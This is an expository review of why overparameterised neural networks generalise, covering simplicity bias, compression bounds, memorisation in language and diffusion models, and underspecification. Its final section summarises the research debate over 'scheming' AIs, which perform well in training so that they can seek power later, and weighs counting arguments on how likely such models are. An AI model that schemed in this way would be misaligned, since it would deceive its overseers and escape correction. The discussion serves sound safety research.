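Suppose the training points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x, the curve y = x³ and any mixture of the two whose coefficients add up to 1 all pass through these points. Among exact fits of degree 3 or less, the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients is 0.5x + 0.5x³, which predicts 5 at x = 2. With the growing penalty, the best exact fit is 0.8x + 0.2x³, which predicts 3.2, closer to the line's prediction of 2. A fourth training point on the line would make the line the only exact fit of degree 3 or less.

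Wilson found that a polynomial of degree 150 with this penalty described two wavy curves reasonably well and could also fit pure noise exactly. On three problems, a polynomial of degree 15 with a growing penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, whatever the amount of data.

Wilson's other main example repeats the noisy-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process. The model fitted every training label, but its accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose. Its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels under the model before it is fitted to any data, also fell steadily, as did a ResNet's. The marginal likelihood corresponds to a PAC-Bayes bound, and it distinguishes real labels from random ones, which Zhang and colleagues required of any measure of generalisation.

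The examples show that models other than deep networks can fit noise and still predict well from structured data, but they don't show that fitting noise is harmless, since the Gaussian process lost accuracy as the noise increased. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" for any model that can fit pure noise but generalises on structured data, which is a weaker condition than the statisticians use.

Wilson also chose the polynomial's preference by hand, whereas a network's preference comes from its architecture and training. In Wilson's view, researchers still don't know why larger networks seem to prefer compressible solutions more strongly. Wilson also agrees that networks are unusually good at learning their own features. For example, photographs of two people facing the same way may have few pixel values in common, but a network trained to predict the angle of a face can learn to represent them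 similarly.

### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues don't dispute that learning methods prefer some exact fits to others, but they object that the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like a familiar principle, Occam's razor. In the classical theorems, simplicity means that a class of models has low capacity. The guarantee doesn't require the individual models, or the truth, to be simple. If the class contains no good model, the training error will probably be high, and the researcher will notice.

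In the newer explanations, simplicity is a property of an individual model. The model class is so flexible that training error is close to zero in any case, so the explanation depends on the preferred model being accurate on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem comparable to the classical ones that connects an individual model's simplicity to good predictions.

They doubt that a robust theorem of this kind is likely, because how simple an individual model is depends on the language used to describe it. For instance, the minimum-norm solution in the earlier example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, was (1, 2), which predicts 4 for the new input (2, 1). Suppose the second feature is a length in centimetres and we switch to millimetres. The training input becomes (1, 20) and the new input becomes (2, 10). The minimum-norm solution is now about (0.012, 0.249), which predicts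 about 2.5. Changing the units has changed which function counts as the simplest.

Wilson replies that the choice of programming language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. A compiler can translate programs from one language into another, so the length of the shortest program differs between two languages by at most the length of the compiler. Wilson puts this at no more than kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data.

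The reply is weaker for small data sets. The best compressed MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues took up 0.38 kilobytes, so the compiler could easily be longer than the model. One extra kilobyte can raise a compression bound by as much as 0.24 with 50,000 examples, but by less than 0.01 with 50 million. The reply also applies only to description length, not to norms or smoothness.

### What compression bounds prove

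Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that norm and margin bounds, which resemble the missing theorem, still concern classes of models, because the proofs use the trained network's norm to pick out a class and then show uniform convergence over it. Compression bounds also resemble the theorem and do concern individual models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in a code fixed beforehand. Lotfi and colleagues justify that condition by pointing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, but this is the assumption that needs support.

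This criticism affects the explanation more than the guarantee. Anyone can check whether a short model fits a particular data set, and if one does, the bound holds without any assumption that the world is simple. But a code that gave its shortest descriptions to bizarre functions, rather than to ones people would call simple, would produce an equally valid bound, though probably a vacuous one for photographs. A tight bound therefore depends on a match between the code and the data, and the bound doesn't explain why they match.

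### Why simple solutions might suit real data

A preference for simple solutions may work because the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher E. K. Chen to treat the simplicity of physical laws as a basic principle of induction, with no deeper justification. They find such a general claim about the world hard to accept as an explanation. Citing the success of machine learning as evidence for the claim would also be circular, since that success is what needs explaining.

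People may also make data simple. Researchers decide what to collect and how to classify and standardise it, and these choices may leave patterns that a flexible learner can find. The idea is more plausible for a curated image collection than for text from the internet, which people mostly collect as they find it.

The third option is to assume only that the preference suits particular kinds of task. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Damien Teney's group, which traces the preference for simplicity to ReLU units and finds it close to ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables. They also cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because photographs have particular statistical regularities. One is power-law scaling, in which a quantity changes by the same factor each time the scale doubles.

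Sterkenburg and colleagues call this option a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with separate studies of separate fields. The regularities may not amount to simplicity, but they may be widespread. Simon and colleagues point out that many images and sounds have power-law spectra, and that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. They think such shared structure partly explains why one learning method works on very different data.

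### How simple are real data?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured how far ordinary data sets compress. A standard compression program reduced a set of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, compared with 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data. For a set of speech recordings, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. Uniformly random text data would have less than a 1 in 10^1,000,000,000 chance of compressing as far as the reviews did.

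This rules out the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems, that all data sets are equally likely. But almost any regularity in the data would rule it out. Simple inputs also don't guarantee simple labels, since the random-label experiments used the same photographs that networks normally learn from.

Explanations based on intrinsic dimension have the same limit. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels. Liang and colleagues' experiments suggest that low intrinsic dimension can make memorisation harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a set of photographs has the same intrinsic dimension whether its labels are true or random.

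Goldblum and colleagues therefore also compressed the labels, using trained networks. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. If the network gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each takes about 0.15 bits, and 50,000 labels take about 7,600 bits, compared with about 166,000 for random labels from ten classes. The total must also include the compressed network and about 20,000 bits of software. This total was still well below the length that random labels would need for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular data sets they tried.

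The labels in these data sets are therefore simple in the sense that compression bounds require, but the result doesn't explain why. A small network that predicts labels accurately is a compressed description of them, so the result partly restates that networks learn these tasks.

Testing a network on data it wasn't designed for gives more independent evidence. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables, including records of advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel for each feature. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special relationship, so a convolutional network's assumptions about pictures don't apply. Convolutional networks still predicted well on these images, and compression bounds came close to their test errors. This suggests that the networks have a general preference that also suits data unlike photographs. This result need not conflict with the finding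 by Teney's group, because a preference can be useful for tabular data without being the best one.

What counts as simple for a network depends partly on its architecture, which supports the objection about language. So the preference isn't exactly for low Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can contain a loop that runs a million times, but a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers therefore can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

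If different tasks need different preferences, choosing among them need not take much data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best, there is a 99% probability that its error on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. They also used a soft preference to combine two models, averaging the outputs of a small convolutional network, which did better on CIFAR, and a large transformer, which did better on ImageNet, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. The combination did well on both. Neither result guarantees that a suitable model is among the candidates.

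### Measuring the match between model and task

Researchers can measure how well a kernel machine's preferences suit a task without deciding whether either is simple. A kernel has a set of basic patterns, its eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. Kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn patterns with larger eigenvalues. The target function is a weighted sum of these patterns, and the square of each pattern's weight is its power, or its share of the target's overall variation. A task is well aligned with the kernel if most of the power lies in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

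Suppose a training set is just large enough for the model to learn the top ten patterns and no others. If those ten account for 90% of the target's power, the remaining squared error is 10% of what it would be without learning; if they account for 20%, it is 80%. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) gives a full version of this calculation, which accurately predicted how test error fell with more data on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Any part of the target that the kernel can't represent acts as noise.

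That calculation starts from the kernel's eigenfunctions for the data. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) derive approximate eigenfunctions from the covariance of the inputs, which measures how strongly the pixel values vary together. For common kernels, the eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian data. They prove this for Gaussian inputs and find that real images are often close enough to Gaussian for the approximation to work. After also measuring the mix of polynomials that makes up the target, they predicted test error at different training set sizes on datasets including SVHN and ImageNet.

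This is strong evidence for the missing premise in the case of kernels, because it replaces a general appeal to simplicity with a quantity that can turn out high or low. It also answers much of the objection about language, because the kernel fixes the language and we can measure whether that language suits the task. The theory does not explain why real labels depend so much on the patterns that kernels learn first, since it takes this dependence as an input.

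The results are less conclusive for deep networks. Karkada and colleagues found that fully connected networks, which learn their own features, learned Hermite polynomials in the predicted order. But Simon and colleagues point out that models with fixed features often need more data than real networks do. A kernel calculation can therefore make a task look harder than it is for a network.

### What should an explanation deliver?

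In classical learning theory, researchers look for guarantees that hold whatever the source of the data. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of what usually happens, even without a guarantee. They follow the example of physicists, who can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would use the rules of training to predict overall quantities, such as test loss, precisely enough for experiments to refute it. They also want its limits to be specified.

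By this standard, the kernel predictions are a success. However, their accuracy on several image datasets does not guarantee that they will be accurate on another, whereas a valid bound holds for any source of independent examples.

Simon and colleagues agree that networks have an implicit bias towards simple functions, but ask how the architecture, the training process and the data produce it. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask why that bias leads to accurate predictions. Answering either question could leave the other open. For example, a complete account of how gradient descent reaches low-rank solutions wouldn't show that such solutions are suited to photographs.

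Learning mechanics has few practical results so far. Simon and colleagues accept that no theory can yet predict, from the data and the architecture, how quickly test loss will fall as realistic networks grow. The clearest practical success is a method that adjusts the starting weights and the learning rate to a network's width, so that the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. Engineers can then find that base rate on a small network and use it for a large one.

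The method for choosing learning rates grew out of work on infinitely wide networks. In the first version of that theory to cover training, the features stayed fixed, unlike those of most real networks. Later versions scaled the output layer differently, which allowed features to change and led to the method. This is a good reason to take the programme seriously, because researchers corrected a flaw in an idealised model and got a prediction that engineers can use. Although the method helps to train networks efficiently, it doesn't explain why they predict well on new examples.

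Predicting overall quantities also wouldn't reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which Nanda and colleagues used to work out how a small transformer adds numbers by rotation.

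## Does the puzzle arise for language and image-generating models?

The experiments behind the puzzle mostly trained image classifiers for many passes over the same pictures. Simon and colleagues think language models and image generators have made the mysteries of deep learning "arguably deeper". Yet the original puzzle largely disappears for a language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times. It returns when text is scarce and the model has to be trained on the same text repeatedly. The puzzle is more severe for image generators, because one that fitted its training objective perfectly would only copy its training images.

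### More text than a model can hold

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes an open-weight model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in a look-up memory, or about 60 training tokens per parameter. The small Inception network, by contrast, had 33 parameters per image. Smaller language models can have even more tokens per parameter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 19 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, or some 2,400 per parameter, and 17 trillion for one with 70 billion, or about 240.

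To memorise a text, a model must store whatever a general knowledge of the language can't predict. Suppose that is 2 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits. The sixty training tokens for each parameter would then need about 170 bits. A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits, so DeepSeek's model couldn't store its whole training set even if it used every parameter for that.

A single pass also makes the training loss a fair test on new text, because the loss on each batch is calculated before the model is updated on it. The model can't lower that loss by memorising the batch, so no large gap between training and test loss can develop. Few training runs are strictly single passes, however. DeepSeek-AI mentions epoch counts for some of its documents, so its model was probably trained on part of its text more than once.

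A language model trained on many tokens per parameter isn't overparameterised in the sense that the image classifiers were. This ratio also helps keep compression bounds for language models below the level of guessing, and Wilson cites such bounds as evidence that long-standing theory already covers these models. But a small gap between training and test loss doesn't explain why the loss on text becomes so low. That depends on how much structure the text contains and how well the network learns it.

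### Measuring storage in bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used compression to measure how much a model stores about a text. If access to the trained model lets us encode the text in fewer bits, the number of bits saved is the measure. To separate memorised details from general knowledge of the language, they counted only the bits saved beyond what a reference model trained on much more data would save.

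They first removed general knowledge by training small transformers on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn independently from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704 bits. The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters, for example, stored at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

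These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. They also depend on the set-up. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge after 1,000 exposures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 in a test on random labels modelled on the one by Morris and colleagues. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4.

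Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's model could hold about 2.7 trillion bits, enough to memorise roughly 2% of its training tokens. This estimate is rough because the model activates only a small part of its network for each token, but *Physics of Language Models* finds that this kind of design reduces capacity only slightly. Two per cent of 45 trillion tokens is still about 900 billion, so a model can memorise many particular passages. Some of this memorisation may be useful if the long-tail argument about rare examples applies to text. Developers may still want to prevent word-for-word copying, and the Apertus team trained the first version of its models in a way that suppressed it.

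Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. While the data fitted within a model's capacity, the model mostly memorised them and predicted new text poorly. Test loss rose as the data approached that capacity and fell quickly once they exceeded it, which is a form of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest, without testing it separately, that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. With enough data, the models completed passages from the training set about as often as passages they had never seen, so their successes came from general prediction. That result doesn't cover passages that occur many times in the training data, because the experiment had none.

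### When text runs short

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers who run out of new text can train on the same text repeatedly, and with enough repetition a large model can memorise it. Kim and colleagues deliberately created a shortage by limiting their training data to 200 million tokens. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, or 7 per token.

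With the customary weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs made the test loss rise. So did too many parameters. The model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues had tuned the number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
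| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were better again. The test loss closely followed

loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest, whereas the best loss with the customary weight decay was 3.75. To match the largest model without the stronger penalty, Kim and colleagues estimate, they would have needed about twice as much text.

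Averaging the predictions of separately trained models worked better still. An average of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 that the formula gives for a single model of unlimited size. The best models for averaging had trained for more epochs with less weight decay than the best single model. Each was therefore more overfitted, but averaging cancels errors that the models don't share.

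Kim and colleagues also generated text with eight such models averaged together, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained on the original text alone. A network of that size can evidently represent a better function than ordinary training found. The extra parameters in the group of eight helped to find that function but were not needed to represent it.

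Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat the cost of repetition as an addition to the loss that the same amount of fresh text would give. In its simplest form, the addition is

P · R · N/U

where R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant that depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%.

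This cost can favour a larger model trained for fewer epochs. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of computation, Lovelace and colleagues could train 700 million parameters for 10 epochs or 2.2 billion for 3. The factor R · N/U is 12.6 for the first option and 8.8 for the second. They trained both, and the larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4 for the smaller. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

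Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, studied the effect of repeating training text without weight decay or dropout. On one billion different tokens of web text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4. A second epoch was worth between 87% and 102% as much as fresh text, depending on the model and the amount of training.

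Without regularisation, however, their fitted curves reach the lowest loss for 500 million tokens at only 164 million parameters. Beyond that point, more computation raised the loss, no matter how they divided it between model size and epochs within the range they tested. They acknowledge that much larger models trained only briefly might still do better, as Lovelace and colleagues found, and that strong weight decay can change the result.

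Chai and Xiong also found that a smaller gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text can accompany worse predictions. They normally showed the model all the text once before repeating any of it. When they repeated each block of text several times in a row, the gap almost disappeared, but the loss on unseen text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Is regularisation inessential after all?

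In the early tests on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised an image classifier's accuracy by only 0.3 points. When language models are trained on repeated text, weight decay can determine whether a larger model is better or worse than a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion from the early tests still holds in its narrow sense, since the best model with the customary weight decay did far better than guessing. But regularisation can matter more than those tests suggest.

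The most likely reason for the difference is noise. Most CIFAR-10 labels are correct, but the next word in a text is rarely certain, so a model that fits its training text exactly has fitted a lot of noise. Kim and colleagues note that their results agree with linear regression theory, in which the right ridge penalty removes the peak in test error.

The choice of measure may also matter. Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, which overconfidence can raise even while the share of mistakes falls, as in the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also tested their models on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Performance on these questions improved steadily with model size under stronger weight decay, but larger models gained little without it, so the benefit does not come only from less confident predictions.

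Other regularisers can add to the effect of weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training task in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens randomly hidden. This lowered the test loss of models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong weight decay. Chai and Xiong tried splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass, which works somewhat like altering training photographs. This lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte under heavy repetition (16 epochs) but raised it slightly after four or fewer epochs.

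### Fine-tuning starts from a trained model

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a small, specialised data set. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10 million tokens has 800 parameters per token, easily enough to memorise the whole data set. The puzzle arises here in its original form, except that training doesn't start from random weights.

Kim and colleagues studied a similar case when they continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches and repeated passes raised its average score on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 35.8%, but weight decay did not help. One possible reason is that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from what the model has already learned. If language models, like linear regressions, tend to end at a fit close to where they started, a good starting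 point would itself limit overfitting. However, many fine-tuning sets contain far fewer than 4 billion tokens, so the result is only indirect evidence about small ones.

### Image generators and the perfect copy

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. To train one, engineers add noise to real pictures and have a network estimate that noise, which amounts to estimating the clean picture. Suppose the training images are x₁, …, xₙ and the added noise has standard deviation s. Leaving aside a rescaling that many models apply, the estimate with the lowest average squared error on the training set is

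Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/(2s²))

where z is the noisy picture and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The best estimate is therefore an average of the training images, weighted towards those most like z.

Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the training set contains only two images, with values 0 and 1. If the noisy pixel z is 0.6 and the noise level s is 1, the training image 1 gets about 52% of the weight. If s is 0.1, it gets more than 99.99%. As the noise shrinks, the weighted average of the training images approaches the nearest one, so the process ends with a copy of a training image.

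Many functions can fit a classifier's training data exactly, but only one function minimises a diffusion model's training loss, and it reproduces the training images. A preference for some exact fits over others therefore can't explain why diffusion models produce new pictures, so something must keep the network from reaching that minimum.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, argue that whether a diffusion model memorises its training data depends mainly on how long it is trained. They trained U-Nets, a type of convolutional network, on sets of between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

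In a network with 4 million parameters, picture quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images. The network began copying its training images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,000 images, it therefore produces good pictures that aren't copies from about step 100,000 to step 300,000. With 10,000 images, this period lasts until about step 3 million. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before the pictures were good.

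Bonnaire and colleagues found that a larger training set delays copying even when the network sees each image as often as it would in a smaller set. They used all the images at every training step, and the delay still grew in proportion to the number of images. Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time it took to learn to generate good pictures and the time before it began copying.

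They reproduced the two times in a solvable model with a fixed, random first layer. As in a kernel machine, each pattern's eigenvalue sets how fast the model learns it. One group of eigenvalues corresponds to the overall shape of the data and doesn't depend on the number of examples. The other corresponds to the details of individual examples, and when parameters far outnumber examples, the time to learn those details grows in proportion to the number of examples. The main experiments used SGD, but engineers mostly train diffusion models with Adam. In tests on artificial data, Adam also produced two separate times, though after far fewer steps.

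A rival explanation is that the new pictures come from the architecture. Bonnaire and colleagues cite work by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli on convolutional diffusion models. If a network estimates each pixel only from a small patch around it, it lacks the information to match the whole picture to one in the training set. It can reproduce familiar details but may combine them in new arrangements. It would keep producing new pictures however long it trained.

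The U-Nets did copy when trained for long enough on few images, so their architecture alone didn't prevent copying. But a U-Net also combines information from distant parts of a picture, so this result is a weak test of networks that process only small patches. The two accounts may apply to different amounts of data. Bonnaire and colleagues accept that once a training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network can no longer represent the copying function, and training time stops mattering. Neither restraint fully prevents copying in practice. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used image generators, reproduced some training images.

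## Do the explanations predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Test error is a poor guide to how a model behaves on inputs that the source of the training data rarely or never produces. Suppose a regression has two features that are always equal in the training data, and the target equals their shared value. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all predict perfectly on any test set from the same source. On a new input where the features are 1 and 0, they predict 1, 0 and ½. We can't find out which weights are right by collecting more data from the same source, so a theory can explain low test error without explaining how a model behaves on other inputs.

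### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data from the training source. Such models may behave very differently on other data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which early infections grow at the rate

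β − 1/D

where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 both for β = 0.3 with D = 10 and for β = 0.7 with D = 2, so early case numbers can't distinguish them. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected if D is 10, and under 5% if D is 2.

To look for the same problem in deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger pretrained model. They tested all the copies on corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation among copies in brackets.

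| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much among the ResNet copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary test images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images.

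This variation points to a problem other than a misleading training set. In one medical data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Because the marks helped to predict the labels, any model that minimised error on those data would tend to use them. If all failures had this cause, identically trained copies should fail in the same way.

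D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in language models. They fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and all the versions matched human ratings about equally well. They then measured how closely each version's association of women with particular jobs followed US employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. The evidence from medical images was less clear. Classifiers of eye disease varied more on photographs from a new type of camera, but chance could explain most of the variation between skin types in classifiers of skin conditions.

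D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model with a fixed, random first layer, like those used to explain double descent. Two such models with different random features have the same test error, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error and barely affect the other. They could calculate both effects for very large models. The mathematics of double descent can therefore predict behaviour on some unfamiliar data, if someone specifies how the data change.

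Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a speech recogniser built on a language model. They fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out audiobook speech, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same weights, so the differences can't have come from initialisation. Most of the variation remained when dropout was switched off, which points to the order of the training examples.

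Ginjala and colleagues focused on how much the system's performance differs between groups. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.7 points between seeds. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's influence on gaps between groups but didn't remove it. Increasing clean speech from 100 to 460 hours had strengthened that influence, so more data of the same kind may not help.

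### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to ignore better information. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using images with two halves. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a 1 with a truck. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the digits at random, the networks did no better than guessing. Swapping the photographs made no difference, even though one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from photographs alone.

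A preference this strong can even raise ordinary test error. In another experiment, a single cut on one feature classified 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other features could classify every example correctly, but only with several cuts, because the classes alternated in seven bands along it. Fully connected networks relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Without that feature, they learned the others and reached 100%. Neither averaging several networks nor training them on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

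These results also limit what the theory of implicit bias can predict. Gradient descent leads linear classifiers to the widest margin, and in these data the boundary with the widest margin would use all the features. The networks learned a boundary with a much narrower margin. Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, even an overparameterised one, on a simplified version of the data. They designed the data to have an extreme contrast between simple and complex features, so the experiments don't show how often networks ignore useful features in ordinary photographs.

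Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat it as choosing the model with the lowest total of

bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. Suppose the task is to classify birds as water birds or land birds. A model that uses only the background takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label. One that uses the bird's shape takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. One that also works out where each photograph was taken takes 50,000 bits and wastes none. The background wins below 20,000 examples, the shape wins from there to 450,000, and the most complex model wins beyond that.

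More data can therefore make a model more reliable in new places at first and less reliable later, because the most complex model depends on details of the places in the training set. Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits, with a misleading colour as the simple clue and a set of watermarks as the complex one. The networks moved between features in the predicted order. A compression bound cannot be used to predict such failures, because it covers only data from the training source. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the more general point that the shortest rule that fits may depend on a pattern that holds only in the training data.

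A few counterexamples in the training set can sometimes correct a shortcut. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that agree with it add little to the gradient. The minority that contradict it then have more influence, which can be enough for capable models to learn the better rule. Mislabelled examples come to dominate late training for the same reason, but these counterexamples are labelled correctly.

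A strong preference for simplicity is not always harmful on unfamiliar data. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) varied the strength of this preference in image classifiers based on CLIP, for example by making the units respond more smoothly. They measured it by how much more the outputs depended on gradual changes across an image than on fine detail. Models with a stronger preference did better on images from new sources but were more vulnerable to pixel changes designed to fool them. These results are correlations, and smoothing the units may have had other effects.

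### Counting the goals that fit

AI safety researchers disagree about whether the success of overparameterised networks is reassuring about the goals future models might acquire. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer could behave just like a model that sincerely pursues the intended goal, so good performance in training wouldn't distinguish the two.

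One argument for expecting schemers is that more goals lead to scheming than to good performance without it. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to seek power, and so to perform well in training, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. If more goals lead to scheming, training may be more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate was a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans, understood its own situation and was trained by the standard methods of 2023. Carlsmith also warned that counting goals can neglect the pressures that training applies.

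In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that networks always overfit. They cite a network trained on 992 additions of numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training set. Nearly all of them fail on new problems, yet the network generalised. The no-free-lunch theorems use the same kind of count, which doesn't predict the network's behaviour because training doesn't pick all functions with equal probability. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

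Commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, objected that a proper count doesn't predict overfitting, because it should count the parameter settings or programs that produce each function, and simple functions have more of them. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. A rule that takes 40 bits to state leaves 60 bits free, so 2^60 programs implement it, but only 2^10 programs implement a rule that takes 90 bits. Counting programs therefore gives the same answer as preferring simplicity, and it agrees with the finding that random parameters usually produce simple functions.

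A preference for simplicity could favour either schemers or helpful models. Byrnes argues that leaving a model's goal unspecified takes fewer bits than specifying helpfulness. Any goal would do, because a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal. But deception takes extra computation, since the model must keep track of both the truth and its cover story. This counts against schemers if training favours functions that need little computation. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than any advantage of a simpler goal. That advantage may be small, because both kinds of model would need detailed concepts of things like honesty anyway.

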